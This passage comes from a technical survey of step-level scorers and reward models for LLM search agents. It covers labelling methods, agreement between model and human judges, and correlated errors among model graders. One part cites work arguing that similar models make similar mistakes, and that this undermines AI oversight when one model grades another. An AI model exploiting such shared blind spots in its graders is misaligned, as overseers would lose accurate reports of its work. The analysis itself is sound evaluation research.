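where p is the share of steps with a good label and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. A solution with half its steps good and an R of 0.8 scores 0.24, while one with only good steps scores at most 0.05.

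The full training set had 565,096 solutions, and only 3.57% of its steps had a bad label. A PRM trained on all of it reached an F1 of 65.1 on a human-labelled test, compared with 65.5 for the best-ranked 10% of solutions and 62.9 for a random 10%. A quarter of the solutions chosen by reliability alone gave 62.8, slightly worse than a random quarter at 63.4, probably because the most reliable solutions contained too few mistakes to learn from. On the full data, hard labels gave 65.1 and soft labels gave 61.5.

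Ding and colleagues address the systematic errors of Monte Carlo labels more directly. They compared these labels with the human labels in ProcessBench and found that a model tends to place the first error too early on questions it rarely solves.

They therefore measure how often the model solves each question from the beginning, which they call its self-confidence, and keep only the questions on which this is high. For steps near the first apparent error, they also adjust the label:

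adjusted label = continuation success rate ÷ self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1

If a model solves a question half the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from a step, the adjustment raises the step's label from 0.375 to 0.75. The higher label better reflects that the step lowered the model's chances only moderately. Using ProcessBench as a stand-in for their training data, Ding and colleagues estimate that their method cuts the share of wrongly labelled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% for one model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for another.

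They report a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but the lower figure is for the original model, prompted to judge before any PRM training. The gain therefore includes everything the model learned from training, not just the benefit of cleaner labels. A fairer comparison comes from their experiment combining Monte Carlo labels with labels from QwQ-32B. With 100,000 samples in each case, F1 was 52.5 without the cleaning and 60.8 with it.

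Some of the bias remains, and their best PRM trained without QwQ-32B's labels still rejects too much correct work on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 47.8% of flawless solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. In a small sample of errors, it caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical ones. The method also misses wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because it accepts those solutions as correct without checking their steps.

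## Scoring the search queries of a search agent

The value of a search query depends partly on what the search engine returns, which the agent can't know when it writes the query. A reader therefore can't fully judge a query from the earlier steps alone, as they could a line of algebra. "Birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" is a clear and relevant query, but it failed because the engine returned a politician instead of the actor of the same name. Another engine might have ranked the actor first.

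Wen and colleagues ran their training searches on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gave the agent the five highest-ranked documents. In tests on the open web, the agent got ten snippets. In *PRO-Step*, returning three passages per search instead of one raised the agent's average F1 by 6.4 points. A query's score therefore depends on the search engine as well as the query.

A failed query may be reasonable exploration. Giving credit only to successful queries will discourage such exploration, but never penalizing failed ones will let the agent waste searches.

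The final answer is a poor measure of search quality. Wen and colleagues discarded about 40% of successful trajectories because not every query in them had scored well. *PRO-Step* reports a similar result for Search-R1, a search agent that learned from final answers alone. QwQ-32B labelled at least one step before the answer as bad in a third of Search-R1's correct trajectories.

PRMs trained on mathematics don't transfer well to this task. *PRO-Step* used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the Qwen team's filtered PRMs, to choose among up to 128 trajectories per question. The PRM's choices got worse as the number of candidates grew, and were often worse than taking the most common answer. *PRO-Step* explains that such a PRM judges whether the reasoning is coherent but not whether the retrieved documents support it. It can therefore give a high score to plausible reasoning that the documents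 don't support, and a larger pool contains more of it.

### SmartSearch's scoring rule

Wen and colleagues score each query 0 or 1, using a simple rule and a language model. The rule checks whether the search found anything new:

repeats = documents from this search that an earlier search also returned

novelty = 1 if repeats ≤ K, otherwise 0

K is a fixed threshold, but the paper doesn't give its value. With five documents per search, K has to be between 0 and 4 to have any effect, and an exact repeat of an earlier query then always fails because all five documents are old. The rule compares results, not wording, so a rephrased query that returns the same pages also fails. The rule can also fail a useful query. If K is 3 and a rephrased query returns four old documents and one new one with the missing fact, the query gets a novelty score of 0.

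The language model then judges usefulness. Its prompt contains the user's question, the reference answer and the trajectory up to and including the current results. The model gives a 1 if the query's intent was necessary and the results fully satisfy it. The results don't have to answer the user's whole question, but they must contain information about the exact entity intended, not just a related one.

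score = 1 if novelty = 1 and usefulness = 1, otherwise 0

The teacher, Qwen3-32B, labels queries using this prompt, and the student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The search agent starts from the same 3-billion-parameter model as the student.

The table applies the rule to four queries for the *An Annapolis Story* question. The first two and their scores come from the paper. The third is the paper's rewrite of the second, and the fourth is invented. The counts of repeated documents are assumed, and K is set to 3.

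| Query | Repeats | Intent necessary? | Results contain it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stars in "An Annapolis Story" | 0 | Yes | Yes, the cast | 1 |
| birthdate of Kevin McCarthy | 0 | Yes | No, only the politician's | 0 |
| birthdate of Actor Kevin McCarthy | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| cast of the 1955 film An Annapolis Story | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |

The second and fourth queries both score 0, the second because it was poorly worded despite a sensible aim, and the fourth because it repeated a search that had already succeeded. The scorer also writes an explanation to preserve this difference. For the second query, it wrote that the intent was necessary but the results were about the politician.

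The student then uses that explanation to rewrite the query. If the intent was unnecessary, the student should choose a better one. If the results lacked the expected information, it should keep the intent and change the wording, for example by adding a detail or turning a question into key phrases. In this case it added "Actor".

The score covers only queries, so it can miss faults elsewhere in a trajectory. In another of the paper's examples, the agent is asked for the year of the battle whose site made the archaeologist Douglas D. Scott well known. It searches for his notable sites and finds the Little Bighorn. The search result printed in the paper doesn't date the battle, but the agent correctly answers 1876 from memory. The query deserves a 1 under the rule, and the unsupported date gets no score. Wen and colleagues present this as an efficient use of the agent's own knowledge, which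 is fair when that knowledge is correct.

### PRO-Step's rubric and labels

*PRO-Step* scores thoughts and answers as well as searches. QwQ-32B labels each step good or bad according to six criteria:

| Criterion | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and relations | Keeps to the right entity and relation | Confuses entities, reverses a relation or drifts off the subject |
| Search | Is specific, returns relevant documents or tries a new strategy after a failure | Is vague, repeats a failed attempt or returns irrelevant documents |
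| Reasoning | Extracts useful information or identifies a specific gap | Restates, repeats or invents |
| Answer | Is specific and follows from the documents | Is empty or uncertain, contradicts the documents or goes beyond them |
| Recovery | Follows a failure with a meaningfully different search | Ignores the failure and answers |
| Overconfidence | (none given) | Answers without an earlier successful search |

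QwQ-32B should label a step bad by default, and good only if the step makes a verifiable contribution. It also must not fill gaps with its own knowledge, and should treat claims that the documents don't support as made up. Under these rules, it would probably label the answer "1876" bad, even though the answer is true.

The criteria can conflict. Suppose the McCarthy agent follows its failed search with a new one for birthdays of the film's cast, and again finds nothing relevant. The query meets the recovery criterion for a good rating because it tries a new strategy after a failure, but it also meets a criterion for a bad rating because it returns irrelevant documents. The prompt doesn't specify whether the recovery criterion overrides the default rating of bad. SmartSearch's rule avoids this conflict by always giving 0 to a query that doesn't find the information it was meant to find. Conflicts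 between the criteria may be one reason QwQ-32B and Claude agreed much less on searches than on final answers.

To build the training set, the researchers sampled 16 trajectories for each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Discarding incomplete trajectories left 31,728, with 109,664 steps in total. QwQ-32B labelled 71.4% of the 78,055 searches good, but 46.5% of the 31,062 final answers. A scorer that approved every search would match 71.4% of the search labels.

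QwQ-32B keeps labelling after a bad step because a search agent can recover. In one *PRO-Step* example, a baseline agent confuses Vernon Sewell with John Sewell and gives a wrong answer at its second step. With PRO-Step, the scorer rejects the confused step, and the agent tries other queries until it finds the evidence at the eighth step and answers correctly at the ninth. If labelling had stopped at the confused step, the successful search would have had no label.

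The trained agent often recovers from a failed first search. On 12,576 questions from the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA, its first search found the key passage 4,302 times. A later search found it in another 2,945 cases, at least 36% of the cases in which the first search had failed. In 87% of these recoveries, the very next search succeeded.

The agent's final answer exactly matched the reference in 52.8% of the recovered trajectories and 54.6% of those in which the first search succeeded. Once the agent had recovered, the early failure hardly affected its accuracy on this dataset, which is a good reason to reward the later searches. The comparison leaves out trajectories that never found the passage, so it doesn't show that a failed search is harmless.

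### Who sees the reference answer

A scorer's judgement also depends on what it can see:

| Scorer | Reference answer | Current query's results | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartSearch's teacher and student | Yes | Yes | No |
| PRO-Step's teacher (QwQ-32B) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PRO-Step's student (8B) | No | No | No |

SmartSearch scores a query on whether it was necessary and successful, and the scorer is given the correct answer. This can help the scorer recognise that a convincing result concerns the wrong person, but it can also make a sensible query look unnecessary. For example, the cast list for *An Annapolis Story* names two men, John Derek and Kevin McCarthy. An agent trying to find out which of them was born in 1914 could reasonably look up Derek first and rule him out by his date of birth. But a scorer given McCarthy as the answer may call the search unnecessary and give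 it a 0. SmartSearch's prompt doesn't include a warning against such hindsight, whereas the one in *AgentProcessBench* does.

According to the main text of *PRO-Step*, the teacher labels each step from the question and the steps so far, but the prompt in the appendix contains the full trajectory and the reference answer. The labels from the teacher, QwQ-32B, may therefore reflect whether a doubtful query eventually turned out to be useful.

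The student, based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, is trained on these labels but has much less information than the teacher. Its prompt contains the question, the earlier steps with their documents, and the current thought and query, but not the current query's results. Its score therefore predicts the label the teacher would give the query given those results. Suppose 70% of queries for a common name fail when they don't mention the person's profession. The student's best prediction for any such query is "bad", although 30% of them succeed.

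This makes the student useful for choosing a query before running it, but less reliable for judging what a particular search achieved. Claude and the research team both audited QwQ-32B's labels, so their audits don't show how accurate the student's forecasts are.

SmartSearch's scorer needs questions with known answers. Training sets have these, so it can score searches during training, but it can't score them for a user whose question has no reference answer. Wen and colleagues don't need it to do that, because they want the agent to learn to write better queries on its own.

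*PRO-Step*'s student can score reasoning steps on new questions. On HotpotQA, with 128 trajectories per question, weighting each trajectory's vote by its lowest step score gave an F1 of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for an unweighted vote.

The reference answer can also leak to a model that isn't given it. When SmartSearch's student rewrites a query, its prompt leaves out the answer but includes the scorer's explanation. If the explanation contains the answer, the new query may include a clue the agent could not have had, and the agent would then train on an unrealistic example. The McCarthy rewrite avoids this problem because the word "actor" was already in the question.

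### Measuring information gain

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRINTS*, define a good step by how much it improves the agent's chance of success. To estimate that chance, they have Qwen3-32B continue from the same point eight times, both before and after the step, and count the correct answers:

score = (success rate after the step − success rate before it) × 4

The score runs from −4 to 4. One question is about an event in July 1965 that involved the director of a documentary about the composer Frank Zappa. The agent identifies the director as Alex Winter but suspects he had not been born by then. One possible next step, searching for his date of birth, raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.875 and scores +1.5. Another, assuming the question is wrong and searching for a film premiere, lowers the rate to 0 and scores −2.0.

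This definition can give a high score to a query that finds nothing directly useful but rules out a mistake. It doesn't need a rubric, but the labels are noisy. If the true success rate is 0.5 and a step doesn't change it, the standard error of the score is still about 1 point. Lee and colleagues partly compensate by training on pairs of steps and giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. As in other Monte Carlo methods, the score also depends on the policy, so a query gets little credit if the policy would have found the same fact anyway. *ProRAG* (2026) also avoids a rubric and uses tree search to estimate step quality.

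Only the labelling requires the reference answer. The trained scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model, compares four candidate steps before the agent runs any of them. The criteria suggested in its prompt include whether a query is too general or too narrow. The scorer reads a running summary instead of the full history, because search results are long and full of irrelevant text. On two benchmarks, an agent using its scores answered 47.2% of questions correctly on average when the scorer read summaries and 39.5% when it read the full history.

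Rewarding information gain can encourage too much searching. On one set of GAIA questions, accuracy improved as the number of candidates rose to eight, but fell at 16. Lee and colleagues found that the scorer increasingly selected steps that reduced uncertainty, even when another candidate was already the correct answer. The agent then kept searching until it ran out of steps.

### Ranking queries and checking with experts

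*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses excessive searching directly. Its first criterion, sufficiency, makes answering the best action once the agent has enough information. The second, utility, favours precise queries that help answer the question, and the third, redundancy, counts against queries that repeat earlier ones. GPT-4o ranks several candidate actions by these criteria without seeing the reference answer or the results of the candidate queries. It must also assume that the agent knows only what it has retrieved.

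The researchers then keep only trajectories that end in a correct answer, so the reference answer still affects the training data. This filter also removes good searches that didn't lead to a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can answer correctly after a poor query if it already knows enough, but the filter doesn't remove those cases.

One of the paper's examples, meant to show good query selection, seems to be such a case, because the searches don't support the agent's answer. The agent has to work out how a diabetic patient's medication acts. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's rankings first selects a query about common types of diabetes drug, then one about how metformin works. The second result describes metformin's effect on an enzyme and on glucose production in the liver. The agent then chooses the correct option, increased expression of the gene for GLUT-4,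 which neither printed result mentions. The paper's commentary says that the searches led the agent to sulfonylureas, which close potassium channels, but that action is one of the wrong options.

The comparison with human experts is more informative. Four specialists annotated 200 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and Xiong and colleagues compared their preferences with those of reward models trained on other MedQA questions:

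| Source of the reward model's labels | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rankings | 85.85% |
| Monte Carlo continuations | 71.03% |
| Random choice | 50.00% |

Choosing actions with the model trained on continuations also gave almost the same answer accuracy as choosing them at random. Multiple-choice questions may be particularly hard for this method. The underlying agent answered 61.8% of the test questions correctly without searching, so many continuations would reach the correct answer whatever the query.

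The 85.85% figure is for the trained reward model, not GPT-4o, although the paper uses it to argue that GPT-4o's annotations are reliable. It also covers choices between actions, some of which are final answers, so it isn't directly comparable with agreement on good and bad labels for individual searches. Random choice would reach 50%, so the figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72. The paper doesn't report how often the four experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much higher the figure could go.

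## Comparing student, teacher and human scores

To check their scorers, Wen and colleagues had human annotators, the teacher (Qwen3-32B) and the student (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) score every query in 100 randomly chosen trajectories. The teacher agreed with the annotators on nearly 90% of queries, the student agreed with the teacher on over 85%, and the student agreed with the annotators on over 80%. Wen and colleagues call the last result "entirely acceptable", given how much cheaper the student is to run. Neither *PRO-Step* nor *SRR-Judge* makes all three comparisons.

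The paper omits much of the information needed to interpret these figures. It doesn't report the number of annotators or queries, the share of queries each scorer approved, the agreement between annotators, or any kappa. The agent can search up to ten times per question in tests, so 100 trajectories could contain about 100 to 1,000 queries. The paper also doesn't state whether the annotators saw the reference answer, as both models did, or whether the student had already trained on some of these trajectories.

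It is also unclear whether the scores include SmartSearch's novelty rule. A program applies that rule, so the student and teacher agree on every query that fails it. If 10% of queries failed, an overall agreement of 85% would mean about 83% agreement on the queries the two models judged.

### How the first two figures limit the third

Each score is 0 or 1, so on any query either all three scorers agree or one of them differs from the other two. Teacher–human agreement (A) and student–teacher agreement (B) therefore limit student–human agreement:

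lowest possible = A + B − 1

highest possible = 1 − |A − B|

if the disagreements are independent = A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

With A at 90% and B at 85%, student–human agreement must be between 75% and 95%, and it would be 78% if A and B were independent. The table shows how the queries would divide in each of these cases and at exactly 80%. The student and the human agree when all three scores match or when only the teacher's score differs.

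| | Lowest (75%) | Independent (78%) | 80% | Highest (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 75% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Teacher alone | 0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Human alone | 10% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Student alone | 15% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 5% |

At the lowest value of student-human agreement, the student repeats all of the teacher's disagreements with people and adds its own. At the highest, it agrees with the human whenever the teacher doesn't, which would make it a better scorer than its teacher. A figure just above 80% is close to the independent case. The student would have repeated three quarters of the teacher's disagreements with people and agreed with the human on the rest.

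At 80%, the student would also have differed from the teacher on 25% of the queries where the teacher and the human disagreed, and on only 14% of the others. We would expect this if some queries are hard for every scorer, or if the student had averaged out some of the teacher's random errors. But the evidence for either explanation is very weak. If there were 300 queries, the student and the human would both have disagreed with the teacher on about four or five of them at 78%, and on seven or eight at 80%.

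Rounding alone could explain the gap, since "nearly 90%" and "over 85%" could also describe 89.5% and 88%, for which independence gives 80%. Sampling error is even larger, because with 300 queries from 100 trajectories and the within-trajectory correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, a measured 80% could be off by about 6 points either way. The result therefore doesn't show whether the student corrects some of its teacher's errors or almost none.

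All this assumes that "overlap" in the paper means raw agreement. If it means the stricter overlap used in information retrieval, the 78% would no longer hold, but the limits of 75% and 95% would, because 1 minus that overlap obeys the same triangle inequality.

The table also can't show who was right. When the two models agree and the human differs, the human may have made a mistake. At 80%, the human would differ from both models on about 22 queries out of 300, few enough for a second person to check in an afternoon.

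### What each comparison tests

Teacher–human agreement tests the quality of the training labels, and student–teacher agreement tests whether the student learned to reproduce them. Student–human agreement tests the scorer that the developer will actually use. The kappas in this table assume agreement of exactly 90%, 85% and 80%, and that both scorers in each pair approve the same share of queries:

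| Comparison | Agreement reported by Wen and colleagues | Kappa if half are good | Kappa if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and human | Nearly 90% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Student and teacher | Over 85% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Student and human | Over 80% | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The last column may be closer to the truth. Wen and colleagues kept about 60% of their successful training trajectories, those in which every query scored 1. If the successful trajectories averaged two or three queries with independent scores, between 77% and 84% of their queries scored 1. The share is presumably lower in failed trajectories, and the 100 test trajectories may have included many failed ones.

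Student–teacher agreement is the easiest of the three to measure because it doesn't require human annotators, but it is the least informative about accuracy. Agreement can be high because the student has learned the teacher's errors, and lower agreement is a good sign if the student has averaged out the teacher's random mistakes.

*PRO-Step* reports only teacher–human agreement, which was 84% in the research team's audit of 50 trajectories. The appendix doesn't give a kappa, the number of annotators or a breakdown by type of step. If both the team and QwQ-32B approved 64% of the steps, as QwQ-32B did in the full training data, kappa would be about 0.65.

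In the separate model audit, Claude's agreement with QwQ-32B is still about 81% after reweighting the results to match the mix of searches, answers and reasoning in the training data. The team's agreement is a little higher, at 84%, but 50 trajectories are too few to tell whether the difference is real. Claude's agreement was lower on searches than on final answers, and the same may be true of the team's.

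Neither audit tested the trained student. If it matched QwQ-32B on 85% of steps, its agreement with people could be anywhere from 69% to 99%, so only a direct comparison would show how often it agrees with them.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

Whether 80% is good depends on how often two people would agree. If two people agree on 82% of queries, a student at 80% is nearly as good as a second annotator. If they agree on 95%, the student makes many mistakes that a person would not. Neither Wen and colleagues nor *PRO-Step* reports how often two people agreed.

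*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a verifier's judgments with those of people. The verifier is a program built around GPT-5.2 that judges agents operating a web browser. It gives each trajectory an outcome label, for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process score, for how well the agent carried it out. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full process credit and still fail on outcome. The process score covers the whole trajectory, so it is coarser than a step label. For the comparison with people, a process score of at least 0.8 counted as a success.

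On 140 trajectories labelled by in-house experts, the verifier's kappa with the experts was 0.64 for outcome and 0.59 for process. On another 106, labelled by outside annotators, it was 0.58 and 0.43. The outside annotators agreed with each other about as much as the verifier agreed with them. Their kappa was 0.36 to 0.45 for process, depending on how the researchers measured it, and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. Before seeing the verifier's output, two annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 tasks and about the process of 29.

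Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the verifier, because its 0.58 measures agreement with the annotators' combined labels, with a third person breaking ties. Combining labels removes some individual mistakes, so a combined label is usually easier to match than one person's.

The annotators judged each trajectory twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with their outcome judgements was 0.39 before they saw its verdict and 0.63 after. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other before seeing the verdict, well above the verifier's 0.39, so the claim of human-level agreement depends on which labels one uses.

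Part of the rise probably comes from annotators correcting real mistakes. About 17% of the outcome judgements changed, nearly all from success to failure after the verifier pointed out a fault. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result, but a cheaper car was still visible in the filtered list. The annotator later wrote that they had given too much credit to work that "looked mostly correct". Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the kappas can't separate the two effects.

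Agreement between humans can change how a model's agreement with a human should be read, as a small test on a different kind of label shows. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into broad categories, such as planning or retrieval, each with narrower subcategories. A model's kappa with one of the researchers was almost the same for the broad categories (0.74) and the narrow ones (0.71). Two researchers reached 0.87 and 0.72 with each other, so the model was close to human agreement only on the narrow categories. The test used 20 sentences, so one different label could change these values noticeably.

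### How 20 models did on agent steps

*AgentProcessBench* gives a broader picture of how well models match people, because it tested 20 models with the same prompt on the same 8,509 steps. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, matched 81.6% of step labels and 65.8% of first-error labels, as mentioned earlier. The results for the two sets of search tasks vary widely:

| Model | HotpotQA, steps | HotpotQA, first error | GAIA, steps | GAIA, first error |
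|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 75.8% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 72.3% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 70.4% | 69.2% | 60.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 70.0% | 64.8% | 53.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 59.2% | 35.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.3% | 58.4% | 22.5% | 27.6% |

The benchmark's statistics imply that people labelled about 63% of all steps +1. A scorer that approved everything would therefore match about 63% of the labels, and at least eight of the 20 models did worse. The share of steps labelled +1 is about 53% for HotpotQA and about 38% for GAIA, where failed trajectories are long and full of bad steps. The two smallest models in the table did worse on GAIA than a scorer that approved everything.

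These small models are about the size of the student that Wen and colleagues trained, but they were only prompted. The results aren't directly comparable, since *AgentProcessBench* has three labels and its scorers don't see the reference answer. Still, they suggest that a model this small needs training before it can score searches well. The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled trajectories, with its step accuracy as the reward. Accuracy on the remaining 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Every task in the benchmark has five trajectories, so unless the researchers split the data by task, the model had already seen many of the test questions during training.

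Gemini, the best model, scored about 2.5 points below the 84.06% reached by the annotators who worked without models' suggestions, a difference within the sampling error. This is the fairest human score to compare it with, because Gemini had no suggestions either. Gemini was not one of the models that supplied the suggestions, so the annotators' exposure to them doesn't explain its lead over the other models.

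The paper doesn't report how often two people picked the same first error, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between 65.8% and 100% is due to the model and how much is due to ambiguous trajectories.

Scorers with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. The models, for example, tend to mark neutral steps +1. The researchers explain that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, such as when the agent uses or ignores a document it found. A person who misjudges such steps in both directions would distort an average score less than a model that nearly always errs towards approval.

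A scorer that agrees more closely with people isn't necessarily more useful either. On GAIA, Gemini in non-thinking mode matched 73.8% of the human step labels, while DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode matched 60.2%. But when the models chose the best of eight trajectories, judging the final result first and the steps second, DeepSeek's choices were correct 64.2% of the time and Gemini's 58.5%. The difference is only three questions out of 53, too few to show that DeepSeek is better, but Gemini's much higher agreement with people brought no visible benefit.

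### Stronger models are not always better judges

Larger and newer models usually score steps better in *AgentProcessBench*, and thinking usually helps. But GPT-5.2-Chat matched 74.8% of step labels, compared with 71.0% for the thinking version of GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that training for conversation gave the chat version an advantage on tasks with many tool calls.

Rosset and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger model by replacing the models inside two older verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with GPT-5.2. On the 140 in-house trajectories, WebVoyager's kappa for outcome rose from 0.31 to 0.43, but WebJudge's fell from 0.44 to 0.33. GPT-5.2 made WebJudge much stricter. It approved only 7% of the failures, down from 22%, but rejected 57% of the successes, up from 33%. On the other dataset, WebJudge's kappa rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31. The researchers' own verifier did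 better than both with the same model, which suggests that its rubric and its handling of screenshots mattered more than the choice of model.

Being good at a task also seems partly separate from being good at judging it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) shows models a partly finished task and two possible ways to continue, and tests whether they choose the better one. It compares 11 models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. GPT-5.5 was eighth at fixing bugs but second at choosing, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was fifth at fixing bugs and tenth at choosing. The overall correlation was positive, but with so few models its 95% interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.89. For the engineering questions alone, the interval includes zero.

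Judging research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the result is only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all.

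The 77% is also an estimate for selected cases only. Researchers first discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues then kept only the labels given with strong confidence. Agreement would presumably be lower on ordinary pairs. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since people spent roughly ten minutes per proposal and the model used few tokens and had no web search. More effort might raise both figures, so the test doesn't show how well people or the model could do.

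A search query is much easier to judge than a research proposal because annotators and models can read its results. The search step most like a proposal is probably an exploratory query whose value depends on what the agent does next. Models and people already disagree most about these steps.

### Correcting a model's scores with a human sample

A developer often wants to know what share of an agent's searches are good, and a student model can estimate this from far more searches than people could read. If the student marks too many searches as good, the estimate will be too high no matter how many it scores. People can correct the estimate by scoring a small sample of the searches themselves.

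Suppose the student scores 100,000 queries and approves 80% of them. People then label a random 400 of the queries, of which the student approved 320 and rejected 80. They find that 272 of the approved queries (85%) are good, and so are 16 of the rejected ones (20%). The corrected estimate is:

share of good queries = 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72

The student agreed with people on 84% of the sample, but its estimate was 8 points too high because it wrongly approved 12% of all queries and wrongly rejected only 4%. Another student with the same 84% agreement but 8% of queries wrong in each direction would have given the correct estimate. A paper should therefore report both kinds of error.

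The sample alone would also have given 72%, because the student happened to approve exactly 80% of it. But its margin of error would be about 4.4 points, and the student's scores on the other 99,600 queries reduce that to about 3.6. Without the student, people would have to label about 600 queries to get the same margin, and a more accurate student would save more labelling. Both margins assume the queries are independent, so they should be wider if several queries come from the same trajectory.

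The correction is valid only for the batch that people sampled. Suppose the developer trains the agent further and the student now approves 90% of its queries. If 85% of approved and 20% of rejected queries are still good, the true share of good queries is 78.5%. If instead the student still approves the same fraction of good queries (68 of every 72) and of bad ones (12 of every 28), the true share is about 91%. The old sample can't show which assumption is right, so people need to label some of the new queries.

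### When a model could replace an annotator

A fair test needs at least three people to label the same steps. The researchers leave out one person and measure how often that person's labels match those of the others, then do the same for the model. After repeating this for each person, they can see whether the model matches the rest of the group as well as a typical member does.

None of these projects ran exactly this test, but several report figures that come close to it:

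| Labels | Model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentProcessBench*, steps, best model | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Rosset and colleagues, outcomes, before seeing the verifier's output | kappa 0.39 | kappa 0.57 |
| Gao and colleagues, broad categories | kappa 0.74 | kappa 0.87 |
| Gao and colleagues, narrow categories | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.72 |
| Baig and colleagues, research proposals | 60% | 77% |

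The best model might pass on agent steps, but a small sample can miss a real difference. Suppose a left-out person matches the others on 89% of steps and the model matches them on 82%. With 300 steps from 100 trajectories and independent mistakes, the margin of error on that 7-point gap would be about 7 points, so the researchers could easily miss it. They should decide beforehand how much worse than a person the model may be, then collect enough labels to rule out a larger gap.

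Models' agreement with human annotators may also differ by type of step. In the *PRO-Step* model audit, the two models agreed far more on final answers than on reasoning steps. If agreement with people follows the same pattern, a project could have a model score the final answers and annotators score the searches and the reasoning.

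## Shared errors and favouritism when one model grades another

Agreement between two scorers is good evidence of accuracy only if they tend to make different mistakes. Two scorers that are each right on 90% of steps, like the annotators in the earlier example, agree on 82% of steps if their errors are independent and on all steps if their errors are identical. The scorers with identical errors agree more often, but the labels they agree on are wrong 10% of the time, compared with about 1% for the independent scorers.

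Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two scorers with the same error rate e and a correlation r between their errors:

agreement = 1 − 2 × e × (1 − e) × (1 − r)

With e at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Agreement | Both wrong | Chance that a shared label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 90.0% |

The rate at which two scorers agree isn't enough to determine both their error rate (e) and the correlation between their errors (r). In *PRO-Step*'s model audit, Claude and QwQ-32B agreed on 81% of steps. Two scorers would agree that often if each were just over 89% accurate and their errors were independent, and their shared labels would be right about 99% of the time. They would also agree that often if each were 80% accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.4, but then their shared labels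 would be right only 87% of the time.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

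Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has disclosed a connection between them.

With good-or-bad labels there is only one wrong label to give, so what matters is how often two scorers are wrong on the same steps. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA. For yes-or-no labels it comes down to:

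similarity = (raw agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This looks like Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the scorers' accuracies instead of their label frequencies. For two scorers that are 90% accurate it is 82%, so a raw agreement of 91% gives a similarity of 0.5. Calculating it requires known correct labels. (The full version also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option.)

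Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

Two 2026 papers measured the same problem in panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which Kohli converts into an effective number of judges:

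effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

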